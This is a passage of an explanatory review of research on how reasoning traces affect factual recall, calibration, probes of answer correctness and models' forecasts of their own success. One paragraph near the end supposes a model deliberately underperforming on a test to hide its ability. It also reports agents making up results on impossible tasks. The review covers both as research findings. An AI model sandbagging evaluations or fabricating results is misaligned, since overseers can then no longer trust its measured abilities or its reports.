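The team then tested whether the extra computation helps regardless of the trace's content. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer trace lets it do more before it answers. The team replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the original length, and had the model answer from that. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 0.206 without thinking to 0.262 with this filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions. To check whether the gain came only from being in thinking mode, the team also tried writing the sentence just once. This helped less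 than the full-length filler, so the length itself made a difference.

In one of the paper's examples, filler alone was enough to produce the right answer. The model was asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking. Its reasoning trace contained only a restatement of the question and a plan to search the web. Filler of the same length also produced 2018, but a single "Let me think." did not.

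To compare different lengths of filler, Gekhman and colleagues combined the results for all values of $k$ up to $N=100$ into one number. If $g_k$ is the relative gain in pass@k over no thinking (0.5 for a rise from 20% to 30%), the number is an average of these gains that gives more weight to larger $k$:

$$\Omega(N) = \frac{2}{N(N+1)}\sum_{k=1}^{N} k\,g_k$$

On SimpleQA-Verified, the gain increased with the amount of filler up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined. No amount of filler did as well as real thinking. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that replacing the working with a row of dots gave their models almost no benefit. The later result may be due to training in long reasoning, but the tasks also differed, since the 2022 study tested arithmetic and SimpleQA-Verified tests recall.

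Since filler didn't account for the whole effect, the content of the traces had to matter too. The traces listed candidate answers and mentioned facts related to the question, but seldom contained step-by-step deductions. The team suspected that recalling one fact makes a related one easier to recall, which they call factual priming. To test this, they used a language model to extract the facts from each trace, and removed anything that restated the question or gave away the answer. They then turned thinking off and supplied the list in the prompt, using meaningless text of similar length as a control. The facts helped considerably more than the control. When the team put the list inside the thinking block instead, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as it did with its full traces, which used far more computation.

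Without thinking, Gemini-2.5-Flash incorrectly named "Jitari Malla" as the 10th King of Nepal. With thinking, it went through the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers took the list from the trace, removed the statement about the 10th king, and gave the model the other nine with thinking off. It answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. The list makes the question closer to "who came after the ninth?", which is evidently easier for the model to answer.

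The King of Nepal is a simpler example than most because his predecessors come in a fixed order. The filter for answers removed statements that tied the answer to the question but left other mentions in place, so some lists may still have contained the right name. How much priming contributes also depends on the measure. In another of the paper's experiments, ordinary thinking scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified with one attempt. If that figure is comparable with the 26.2% for filler, computation alone accounts for most of the gain on a single attempt, and the facts help mainly when the model has many attempts.

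One danger of priming is that the model might make up the facts it primes itself with. Gekhman and colleagues took 100 traces for each question and had Gemini-2.5-Flash check every extracted fact with a web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces whose facts were all true led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

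These gaps exaggerate the harm, because a hard question is likely to produce both false facts and wrong answers. The team therefore compared traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten traces that contained false facts and ten that didn't, and plotted the success rate of the first group against that of the second. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, a much smaller difference than the raw percentages suggest. Even this may be an overestimate, because the success rate of the clean traces sometimes comes from as few as ten of them, and that noise alone pulls a fitted slope below 1. The team also didn't test the effect of inserting false facts, so a false fact and a wrong answer could both result from the same bad start.

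Whatever the cause, the facts in a trace carry some information about whether its answer is right. The team calculated that keeping only traces that contained recalled facts, all of them correct, would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The team used web search to check the facts, and a model relying only on its own weights would have to detect its false statements without it. All the experiments on filler, priming and false facts used a single model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, so other models may depend on the two mechanisms to different degrees.

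### Training a model to recall

Reinforcement learning for reasoning has mostly used mathematics and code, so models may never have learned to reason well about facts. Ma and Hewitt found weak evidence of this in four models, including GPT-5.2. Adding "think step by step" to the prompt raised scores on two sets of factual questions by 0.8 points on average, even though the models were already reasoning. On mathematics problems, the same phrase slightly lowered accuracy for three of the four models.

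They then trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions. An answer earned 1 point for matching the reference exactly and half a point for containing it, and the reward did not depend on the content of the trace. The score on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, while fine-tuning the model on its own successful traces reached only 63.8%. Scores rose less on other benchmarks, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, and from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA, which is much harder. The tests did not measure pass@k, so they can't show whether the model gained access to new facts or became more reliable at recalling facts it could sometimes recall before.

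The trained model's traces did not look better reasoned than the original's. They were slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens compared with 94. Where the trained model succeeded and the original failed, the right answer often appeared earlier in the trace. Ma and Hewitt suggest this may partly reflect calibration, with the model correctly recognising that it doesn't need to think longer. They did not test the idea, but if they are right, rewarding the model only for correct answers also taught it something about when it already knows an answer.

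## What signs does a model have of its own knowledge before it answers?

If a model can recognise that it knows an answer, its computations must differ between the questions it can answer and those it can't. Researchers have found such differences in several places, including the activations at the end of a question and those on a single name. Most of this evidence comes from models that answer straight away. When a model thinks first, both its answer and the signs of whether that answer is right can change.

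### Predicting "I know" from the question alone

Anthropic's 2022 paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested base models of up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers gave a model a question, its own answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. They called the probability it gave to (A) as the next token P(True). P(True) stayed near 50% for typical answers when the prompt contained no examples, but became reasonably well calibrated with 20 examples. On short-answer tasks it improved further when the prompt also listed other answers the model had produced to the same question. The task is hard partly because a model tends to rate its own answers as plausible. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

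For P(IK), which a model gives without seeing an answer, the team sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They gave the model a small extra output and trained it, along with the rest of the model, to predict the label from the last token of the question. The prediction $q$ that minimises the training loss for this question is

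$$q = \arg\min_q\,\bigl[-20\ln q - 10\ln(1-q)\bigr] = \tfrac{20}{30} \approx 0.67$$

P(IK) is therefore an estimate of how often the model will succeed if it tries. On new trivia questions it was very well calibrated, but it transferred unevenly to other tasks. These are the results for the 52-billion-parameter model:

| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score |
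|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Missing last word (LAMBADA) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

On arithmetic, the model trained only on trivia ranked the questions well but gave poor probabilities. On LAMBADA, it gave low scores to almost everything. The word problems were not in either training set. They are the closest of these tasks to what a reasoning model does, because the model wrote out its working before each answer. P(IK) therefore had to predict the result of reasoning that had not happened yet, and after training on trivia alone, it did so only slightly better than chance.

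A high AUROC could also come from recognising which questions are hard for any model. To test this, the team compared two 12-billion-parameter models, trained on different data, on the questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was 5 to 7 points higher on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other got right. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, but the effect is small.

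P(IK) also responded to material in the prompt, though the model had not been trained for this. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer. On word problems, it rose as the researchers revealed more of a correct solution. Incorrect solutions from the model's own failed attempts led to lower scores than correct ones but still partly misled the model. Reasoning models could be misled in the same way, because they constantly read their own unfinished and sometimes mistaken working.

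### Features that mark a familiar name

The researchers had to train the model to produce P(IK) using labelled examples, so P(IK) can't show whether ordinary training teaches a model to tell what it knows from what it doesn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found evidence that it does. They collected names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and tested whether Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters could complete facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest.

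They then used sparse autoencoders with large dictionaries, whose entries researchers call features. For each feature they measured how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names, and took the difference:

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find a general signal of familiarity, the team chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four types of name. They chose a feature for unfamiliar names in the same way. The "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The "unknown" feature was also active more often on 283 song titles from after the models' training data ended. Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

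The autoencoders were trained on the base models, but the features they found also controlled refusals in the instruction-tuned versions. When the team amplified the "unknown" feature in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost every question, even about a well-known basketball player. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, it refused questions about unknown names much less often. Amplifying the "known" feature made it invent facts about "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have linked an existing signal to refusal. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama, and the team had to use strong interventions, about twice the size of the activations they were changing.

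The features also affect recall. Some attention heads, components that copy information between positions in a text, carry facts stored under a name to the point where the model answers. These heads paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Amplifying the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names, so the feature can make it harder for the model to retrieve a fact it has.

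In 2025, Anthropic researchers uncovered more of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an instruction-tuned model, using circuit tracing, which maps how features activate and suppress one another. The model's "can't answer" features appear to be active by default when a user asks a question. An unfamiliar name such as "Michael Batkin" leaves them active, and the model replies that it can't find a record of this person. A familiar name such as "Michael Jordan" activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball" when asked for his sport. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

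The same mechanism can fail without intervention. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. His name was familiar enough to activate some "known answer" features, which weakened the default refusal even though the model did not know a suitable paper. Suppressing those features eventually made it decline to answer. Recognising a name is only a rough sign that the model knows a particular fact about the person. The circuit is also incomplete, because activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

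Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that depends on the whole question. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, they found a feature at the last position before the answer that, excluding refusals, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on statements such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation." The model can therefore have some internal sign of an upcoming mistake and still make it.

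### Why predicting text can produce calibrated answers

These features show that a base model has some information about what it knows, but they don't explain why training on text would make its confidence accurate. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for the accuracy of sampling confidence.

Their first step is to group answers by meaning. Let $p(z\mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes the text $z$ in reply to question $x$, and let $B_x(z)$ be the group that this text belongs to. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" would all be in one group. The probability of answer $k$ is the sum over all the ways of writing it:

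$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z\mid x)$$

The largest of these probabilities is the model's confidence, which researchers estimate by sampling.

Now suppose that the model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Next-token training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. The part of this penalty that depends on the choice between the top answer and all others is the left-hand figure below, and the right-hand figure is what it would be if the model lowered its confidence to 60%:

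$$-(0.6\ln 0.7 + 0.4\ln 0.3) \approx 0.696 \qquad\qquad -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4) \approx 0.673$$

The model can reduce its average loss by 0.023 per question, without learning any new facts, by lowering the probability of its top answer whenever it is 70% confident. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They then assume that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier theoretical work only partly supports this assumption.

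The remaining question is whether the adjustment is easy to learn. The model writes one token at a time, so it has to change the probabilities of individual tokens in order to change the probability of an answer. To bring "Paris" down from 70% to 60%, it must multiply the probability of every text that gives this answer by $m = 9/14$, or about 0.64, and then rescale everything to add up to 1. For a possible next token $t$, let $g(t)$ be the probability that the answer will turn out to be Paris if the model writes $t$. The new probability of the token is

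$$p_{\text{new}}(t) \propto p(t)\,\bigl[1-(1-m)\,g(t)\bigr]$$

If the first token is "Paris", $g$ is 1. If it is "Rome", $g$ is 0. If it is "The", the answer is still open and $g$ is 0.7. Rescaling lowers the probability of "Paris" by a seventh, raises that of "Rome" by a third, and leaves that of "The" unchanged.

To make these changes, the model needs at least a rough estimate of $g$ for each token it might write. Before it writes an answer, it has to predict which answers it is likely to give and how likely each one is. It doesn't need to identify the correct answer. The team proves that a model that can make these predictions could make the adjustment with a small amount of extra computation, but doesn't prove that training would teach it to.

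### When the calibration breaks

The theory predicts that base models will be well calibrated when they answer directly, meaning that their confidence will match their success rate. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions, and sampled 50 answers to each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they replied with a short phrase or a single sentence, including models with under a billion parameters. They were well calibrated even on mathematics, where an immediate answer is often a guess. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

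The argument depends on the loss used in pre-training, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or other training that rewards preferred answers. Many of the instruction-tuned models were indeed miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The clearest comparison was between three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which was also trained on preferences between answers using direct preference optimisation (DPO), was much worse. DPO differs from rewarding a model for correct solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Anthropic's 2022 study found that a single fixed adjustment, which made the probabilities less extreme, largely repaired the calibration of a model trained on human feedback. That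 model's probabilities were therefore still informative, although the training had distorted them.

Even without reinforcement learning, base models that were calibrated when they answered immediately became underconfident on both sets of mathematics problems when they used chain of thought. With chain of thought, their most common answer was often right even when only a modest majority of attempts agreed on it. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts at each problem reach the same answer, and that answer is right on 95% of the problems, the sampling confidence is 60% but the accuracy is 95%. Instruction-tuned models with chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder problems.

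Next-token training should penalise underconfidence too, but underconfidence survives because the model often can't predict its own answer before working it out. To correct the underconfidence, it would have to favour openings that are more likely to lead to its most common answer. When it replies "Paris" directly, the first token may settle the answer. When it begins a long solution with "First, we", it usually can't predict the final number, so it can't tell which openings to favour. If it could work out the answer from the question alone, it would have little need for the chain of thought. The theory therefore requires foresight that the model usually lacks when thinking is useful.

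The team tested this explanation by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each add-on had to predict the distribution of its model's final answers from a GSM8K question alone. This meant anticipating only a short reply when the model answered directly, but predicting the result without going through the working when the model used chain of thought. The better the add-on predicted the model's answers, the better calibrated the model was. This supports the explanation more directly than the comparison between types of model does, though it is still a correlation on one benchmark.

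A reasoning model has usually been trained both with reinforcement learning and in long chains of thought, so the theory gives two separate reasons to doubt that its sampling confidence will be calibrated. The theory doesn't rule calibration out or cover the confidence a model states in words. It also applies only to questions like those in the training data. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues would expect the theory to fail on questions about common misconceptions, where the training text often gives the wrong answer.

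### Signals inside the reasoning trace

A model that can't predict its answer from the question may still detect signs of success or failure as it works. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such signs in QwQ-32B and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They split each reasoning trace wherever the model changed course with words such as "wait" or "alternatively", and had another model find the intermediate answer in each part and mark it right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict that mark from the reasoning model's activations at the end of the part.

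For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on the MATH benchmark, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Most of the probes were well calibrated, with calibration errors between 0.01 and 0.14 across the six models. They transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but a probe trained on GSM8K scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. A probe trained on the puzzles ranked AIME answers well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its calibration error was 0.31. The probes therefore did not reveal a general signal of correctness, though the models may still have one.

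The activations held some information about whether an intermediate answer would be right before the model had written it. On MATH, a probe that read the activations a tenth of the way through a part of the reasoning predicted this correctly 65% of the time, and the best probe did so 79% of the time. But about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so a rule that always predicted "right" would be about as accurate as the best probe. The AUROC is better evidence than accuracy, because that rule would score 0.5.

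The models made poor use of this information. R1-Distill-Llama-8B often kept working after its activations already indicated a correct answer. When the team stopped it as soon as the probe gave an intermediate answer at least a 90% chance of being right, it used 19% fewer tokens and was just as accurate. At an 85% threshold, it used 24% fewer tokens and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training in long reasoning strengthens the signal, because a probe did much worse on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. However, that probe had at most 1,000 training examples, one per problem, while the reasoning model's traces provided more than 6,000. There is some evidence that components for checking an answer exist before reasoning training. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small model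 to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. They found that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop it from checking its results, and they found similar components in its base model and in a DeepSeek-R1 model.

Signs of failure can appear as early as the first step of a solution. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, probed the model's activations after that step. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a simple classifier that read the text of the same step. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model in the study, the probe scored 0.69. The samples were small. The Qwen2.5-3B result comes from 89 problems and has a confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.84.

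An early probe might detect only that the problem is hard, not that this attempt has gone wrong. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Wrong attempts had higher error scores in most of the ordinary models, but the reasoning model showed no such difference on the 14 problems available. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a more mixed result for models that run the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, their activations added little to a measure of question difficulty when the test compared answers to different questions, but they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

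Probes may also pick up clues visible in the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that a classifier using only ten features of the visible answer did at least as well as probes of the activations when models generated answers in the usual way. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge unless researchers have compared it with a good method that uses only the text. Yuan's comparison used a classifier based on word frequencies, which could easily miss a mistake in the mathematics.

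It also matters when activations are read, because a model may explore a wrong idea and then abandon it, so activations from the middle of a trace can reflect a passing hypothesis. In tests of Qwen3 with thinking on, *HSRM* (2026) found that activations from after the thinking block were better than those from the whole trace for choosing among eight solutions to a problem. Signals may also be weaker when the task depends on knowledge. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) studied how much activations change from step to step, which can help predict whether an answer is right. For Qwen3-4B on graduate-level science questions, this measure was highest with thinking off. The paper suggests that a long trace dilutes it with steps that only recall facts or compare options.

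### How reasoning can hide a wrong answer

Readings taken after the reasoning has finished have a different problem, because the reasoning can make a wrong answer look certain. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without chain of thought and recorded the probability of each option. They measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the options (entropy) and how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. These are the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with entropy on the paper's own scale:

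| Benchmark | Accuracy, without → with reasoning | Entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 67% → 88% | 67.7 → 4.9 | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| CommonsenseQA | 59% → 72% | 82.6 → 5.5 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 55% → 77% | 80.7 → 10.6 | 0.72 → 0.64 |

Reasoning made the model more accurate but also almost certain of its answers, including the wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern. A likely reason is that the final answer mostly repeats the conclusion already reached in the trace. The answer's probability then reflects how clearly the trace points to it, and no longer how hard the model found the question.

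The fall in AUROC may overstate how much reasoning weakened the model's probabilities as a signal of correctness. Reasoning corrected many of the model's mistakes, probably the easier ones, and the remaining wrong answers may have been harder to detect by any method. The change in the probabilities is harder to explain this way. Wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than right ones when the model didn't reason, but it gave similarly high probabilities to both when it did.

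Cheng and colleagues then tested several methods of detecting factual errors, on open-ended questions and summaries. Methods that compare repeated answers held up best. Those that use token probabilities and other internal states, or that ask the model to assess itself, declined more, and the more advanced methods lost their usual advantage over measuring how improbable the text was. The study left out probes that need training, so it doesn't contradict the results of Zhang's team. Activations may still contain information about an error when the answer's probability no longer reflects it.

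### What a judgement before thinking can miss

Most of the early signals in this section concern what a model can recall directly. The trivia labels for P(IK) came from direct answers, as did the "known" and "unknown" labels for names. Measuring such a signal before the model reasons keeps reasoning from hiding signs of a mistake, but the signal can be right about direct recall and still be wrong about what the model will retrieve by thinking. Gemini-2.5-Flash, for example, could not name the 10th King of Nepal without thinking, but succeeded after listing the kings in order. A low P(IK) before the trace would have been correct for an immediate answer but wrong for the answer the model gave after thinking.

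This affects more than a few unusual questions. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models could recall 10% to 20% of facts only by thinking. Suppose that out of 100 facts, a model can recall 70 directly, 15 only after thinking and 15 not at all. A perfect predictor of direct recall would mark 30 as unknown, though the model could recall half of those by thinking. If used to predict success with thinking, it would still have an AUROC of about 0.91, because every fact it marks as known is known. But it would predict 70% accuracy instead of the true 85%, and a model that declined every question marked as unknown would lose 15 correct answers.

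Researchers could train P(IK) on the results of attempts with thinking on. The model would then have to predict whether its trace will produce the right cue, as well as whether the fact is stored. The score of 0.75 on word problems suggests that models can do some of this. The experiments on known-name features leave a similar question open, because they used Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which were not trained to write long traces before answering. In a reasoning model, an "unknown" signal might cause it to give up early, or thinking might be able to override the signal.

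## Can a model predict whether it will succeed before it tries?

A forecast is most useful before the work begins, when a user can still send a hard task to a stronger model or the model can turn down a task it would probably get wrong. Anthropic's researchers had to train models on labelled examples to produce such a forecast, P(IK). In more recent experiments, researchers simply ask models for their chance of success, mostly on programming tasks, where automatic tests can check the result.

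### Keeping the forecast ahead of the attempt

With thinking on, a reasoning model may solve a short task before it gives its forecast, and if the company hides the trace, the researcher can't tell. For short tasks, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, therefore set the thinking budget to zero, so the model had to reply with a number at once. For long tasks, they left thinking on, because a model can't search through a software project and edit its files inside its trace. But a zero budget takes away the ability that makes a reasoning model different from other models. With thinking on, a model can still plan much of a long task before it gives its forecast, so some of the work is already done by then.

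### Forecasts for short programs

The first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. The team warned each model that a later failure would have serious consequences, and asked it to give only its chance of success as a percentage. The model attempted the task in a separate run. The team tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking set to zero.

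Every model overestimated its success rate, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at making this distinction. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, and several of them had a higher AUROC than most of the Claude models. A model can therefore get better at programming without getting better at predicting its own results.

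The reasoning models made both their predictions and their attempts without thinking. This made the comparison fair, but it tested how well the models predict what they can do without thinking, and users would usually want to know whether a model will succeed with thinking. Barkan and colleagues call this a significant limitation of their first two experiments.

### Deciding which jobs to take

In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor and received nine offers in a row. Each offer paid $1 for a correct solution to a BigCodeBench task and charged $1 for a wrong one. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Earlier offers, decisions, code and results stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from them.

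The team drew the offers from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, with slight adjustments for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Each trial had nine offers, each solvable or unsolvable, so there were $2^9 = 512$ possible sequences, and the team ran one trial of each. Half of all offers were solvable, so a model that accepted everything or declined everything would earn nothing on average. A model that predicted perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

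If the chance of success is $p$, the expected profit from accepting is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times(-1) = 2p-1$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half, so a model maximises its expected profit by accepting whenever it has a better than even chance of success. Suppose it gets ten offers, and would succeed 80% of the time on five of them and 20% of the time on the other five. With accurate forecasts, it accepts the first five and expects to earn 5 × $0.60 = $3. If it overestimates its chances as 95% and 60%, it accepts all ten under the same rule, and the expected $3 loss on the second five cancels the gain on the first five. Its AUROC hasn't changed, because it still ranks the offers as well as before. It could recover the $3 by accepting only offers with a forecast above 80%. If most of the offers were hard, accepting all of them would lose money on average.

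By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half and its profits had risen, although its forecasts came down much less and its AUROC didn't improve. GPT-4.1's AUROC rose slightly, but it kept accepting almost as many offers as before and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth offer, mainly because they accepted fewer offers. Claude Opus 4 did worse than any Sonnet model. At the ninth offer, every model's average forecast was still above 50%.

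Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions followed their forecasts. They grouped the decisions by the model's profit so far, $w$, and found the cut-off $p_T(w)$ that best separated accepted offers from declined ones. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. To measure caution, they assumed that a model whose forecast is exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between accepting and declining:

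$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1) + \bigl[1-p_T(w)\bigr]\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Here $u(w)$ is the value the model places on a profit of $w$ dollars, with $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$. A cut-off of 50% at $w=0$ gives $u(-1)=-1$, so losing a dollar is as bad as gaining one is good. A cut-off of 70% gives $u(-1)=-0.7/0.3$, or about −2.3. All the models were cautious, meaning that they gave a loss more weight than an equal gain. The team concludes that the models made approximately rational decisions given their forecasts, and did badly because the forecasts were too high.

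This conclusion may be too generous. The model wrote its forecast and its decision on the same line, in that order, so the decision could have followed from the forecast. It was also instructed to decline any contract it wasn't confident about, which would raise the cut-off. A high cut-off could also mean that the model had partly learned to distrust its own forecasts. All the models had solved the first set of tasks and failed the second, so a model could do well by recognising which tasks are hard for any model, without knowing anything about itself.

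In other settings, models' choices follow their abilities less closely. *Nudgeability* (2026) reports on reasoning models that could either answer a problem or hand it to a tool. In 17 of 18 experiments with open-weight models, they used the tool more often on problems they would have failed alone, but the median difference was only 5.6 percentage points. Even when the tool was free and always right, models answered between 19% and 96% of the problems themselves, depending mostly on the task.

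A model may also recognise a problem but fail to act on it. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave GPT-5.5 tasks that nobody could complete as requested, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. It identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks, but it formally gave up for the right reason, without making up a result, in only 26. These tasks test whether the model can see that a job is impossible, which is easier to check than whether the job is beyond its own ability.

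Inflated forecasts could also make some kinds of deception harder. Suppose a model tries to hide its ability by scoring 45% on a test. It predicts that it can answer 90% of the questions, so it deliberately fails half of those. If it can answer only 60%, it will score 30%. Barkan and colleagues argue that current models would miss their target by enough for evaluators to notice.

### Forecasts while the work is under way

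The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix a reported problem in a real software project. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after each one. It gave a final estimate after submitting its work. Even the earliest forecast came after one tool call, so none was made entirely before the attempt. The team tested five OpenAI and five Claude configurations. Four of the ten used thinking: o1, GPT-5.1 at medium effort, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 with up to 4,096 thinking tokens.

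The reasoning models were no better than the others, and sometimes worse, in both overconfidence and AUROC, although the team had expected them to do better. GPT-5.1 is the closest comparison because it ran in both modes. With thinking off, its AUROC was significantly higher after it had finished than at the first step, but with medium effort it was not significantly higher.

All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve. It then fell below its starting value as they slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. People may be better at learning from an attempt. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study led by Trent Cash in which people lowered their estimates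 after doing a task, while chatbots tended to become more overconfident, if they changed at all.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines of code in four files. For each task, one agent (a model that works through a task using tools) wrote the solution, and separate agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. One made its estimate before the work began, and could read the project's files and history but couldn't run or change code. Others judged the work when it was a quarter, half and three quarters done. Once the work was finished, one agent gave it a standard review and another was told to look for bugs. Each cell below gives the average estimate minus the true success rate, in percentage points, followed by the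 AUROC.

| Time of estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% success) | Gemini 3 Pro (22% success) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +35; 0.62 | +77; 0.53 | +37; 0.64 |
| 25% done | +32; 0.53 | +65; 0.49 | +31; 0.62 |
| 50% done | +28; 0.51 | +58; 0.64 | +10; 0.52 |
| 75% done | +12; 0.53 | +45; 0.64 | −10; 0.52 |
| After, ordinary review | +39; 0.58 | +55; 0.51 | +34; 0.55 |
| After, looking for bugs | +26; 0.55 | +40; 0.57 | +20; 0.64 |

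Gemini's advance forecasts averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary from task to task. At the stakes in the contract experiment, GPT-5.2-Codex would lose an average of 30 cents per task if it accepted every task, but its average forecast of about 70% would give it reason to do so.

For all three models, the advance forecast had a higher AUROC than the ordinary review, even though the reviewer had seen the finished work. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution makes a reviewer less critical. In one case, the advance forecast was 45% because the agent doubted that it could find the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer gave the sensible-looking solution an 82% chance of success, but it failed. However, the sample is too small to establish the pattern. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval is 0.50 to 0.75 for the advance forecast and 0.46 to 0.70 for the review.

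Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell about equally on right and wrong solutions, so a fixed rescaling would have worked just as well. For the other two models, it fell more on wrong solutions, but this difference could be due to chance.

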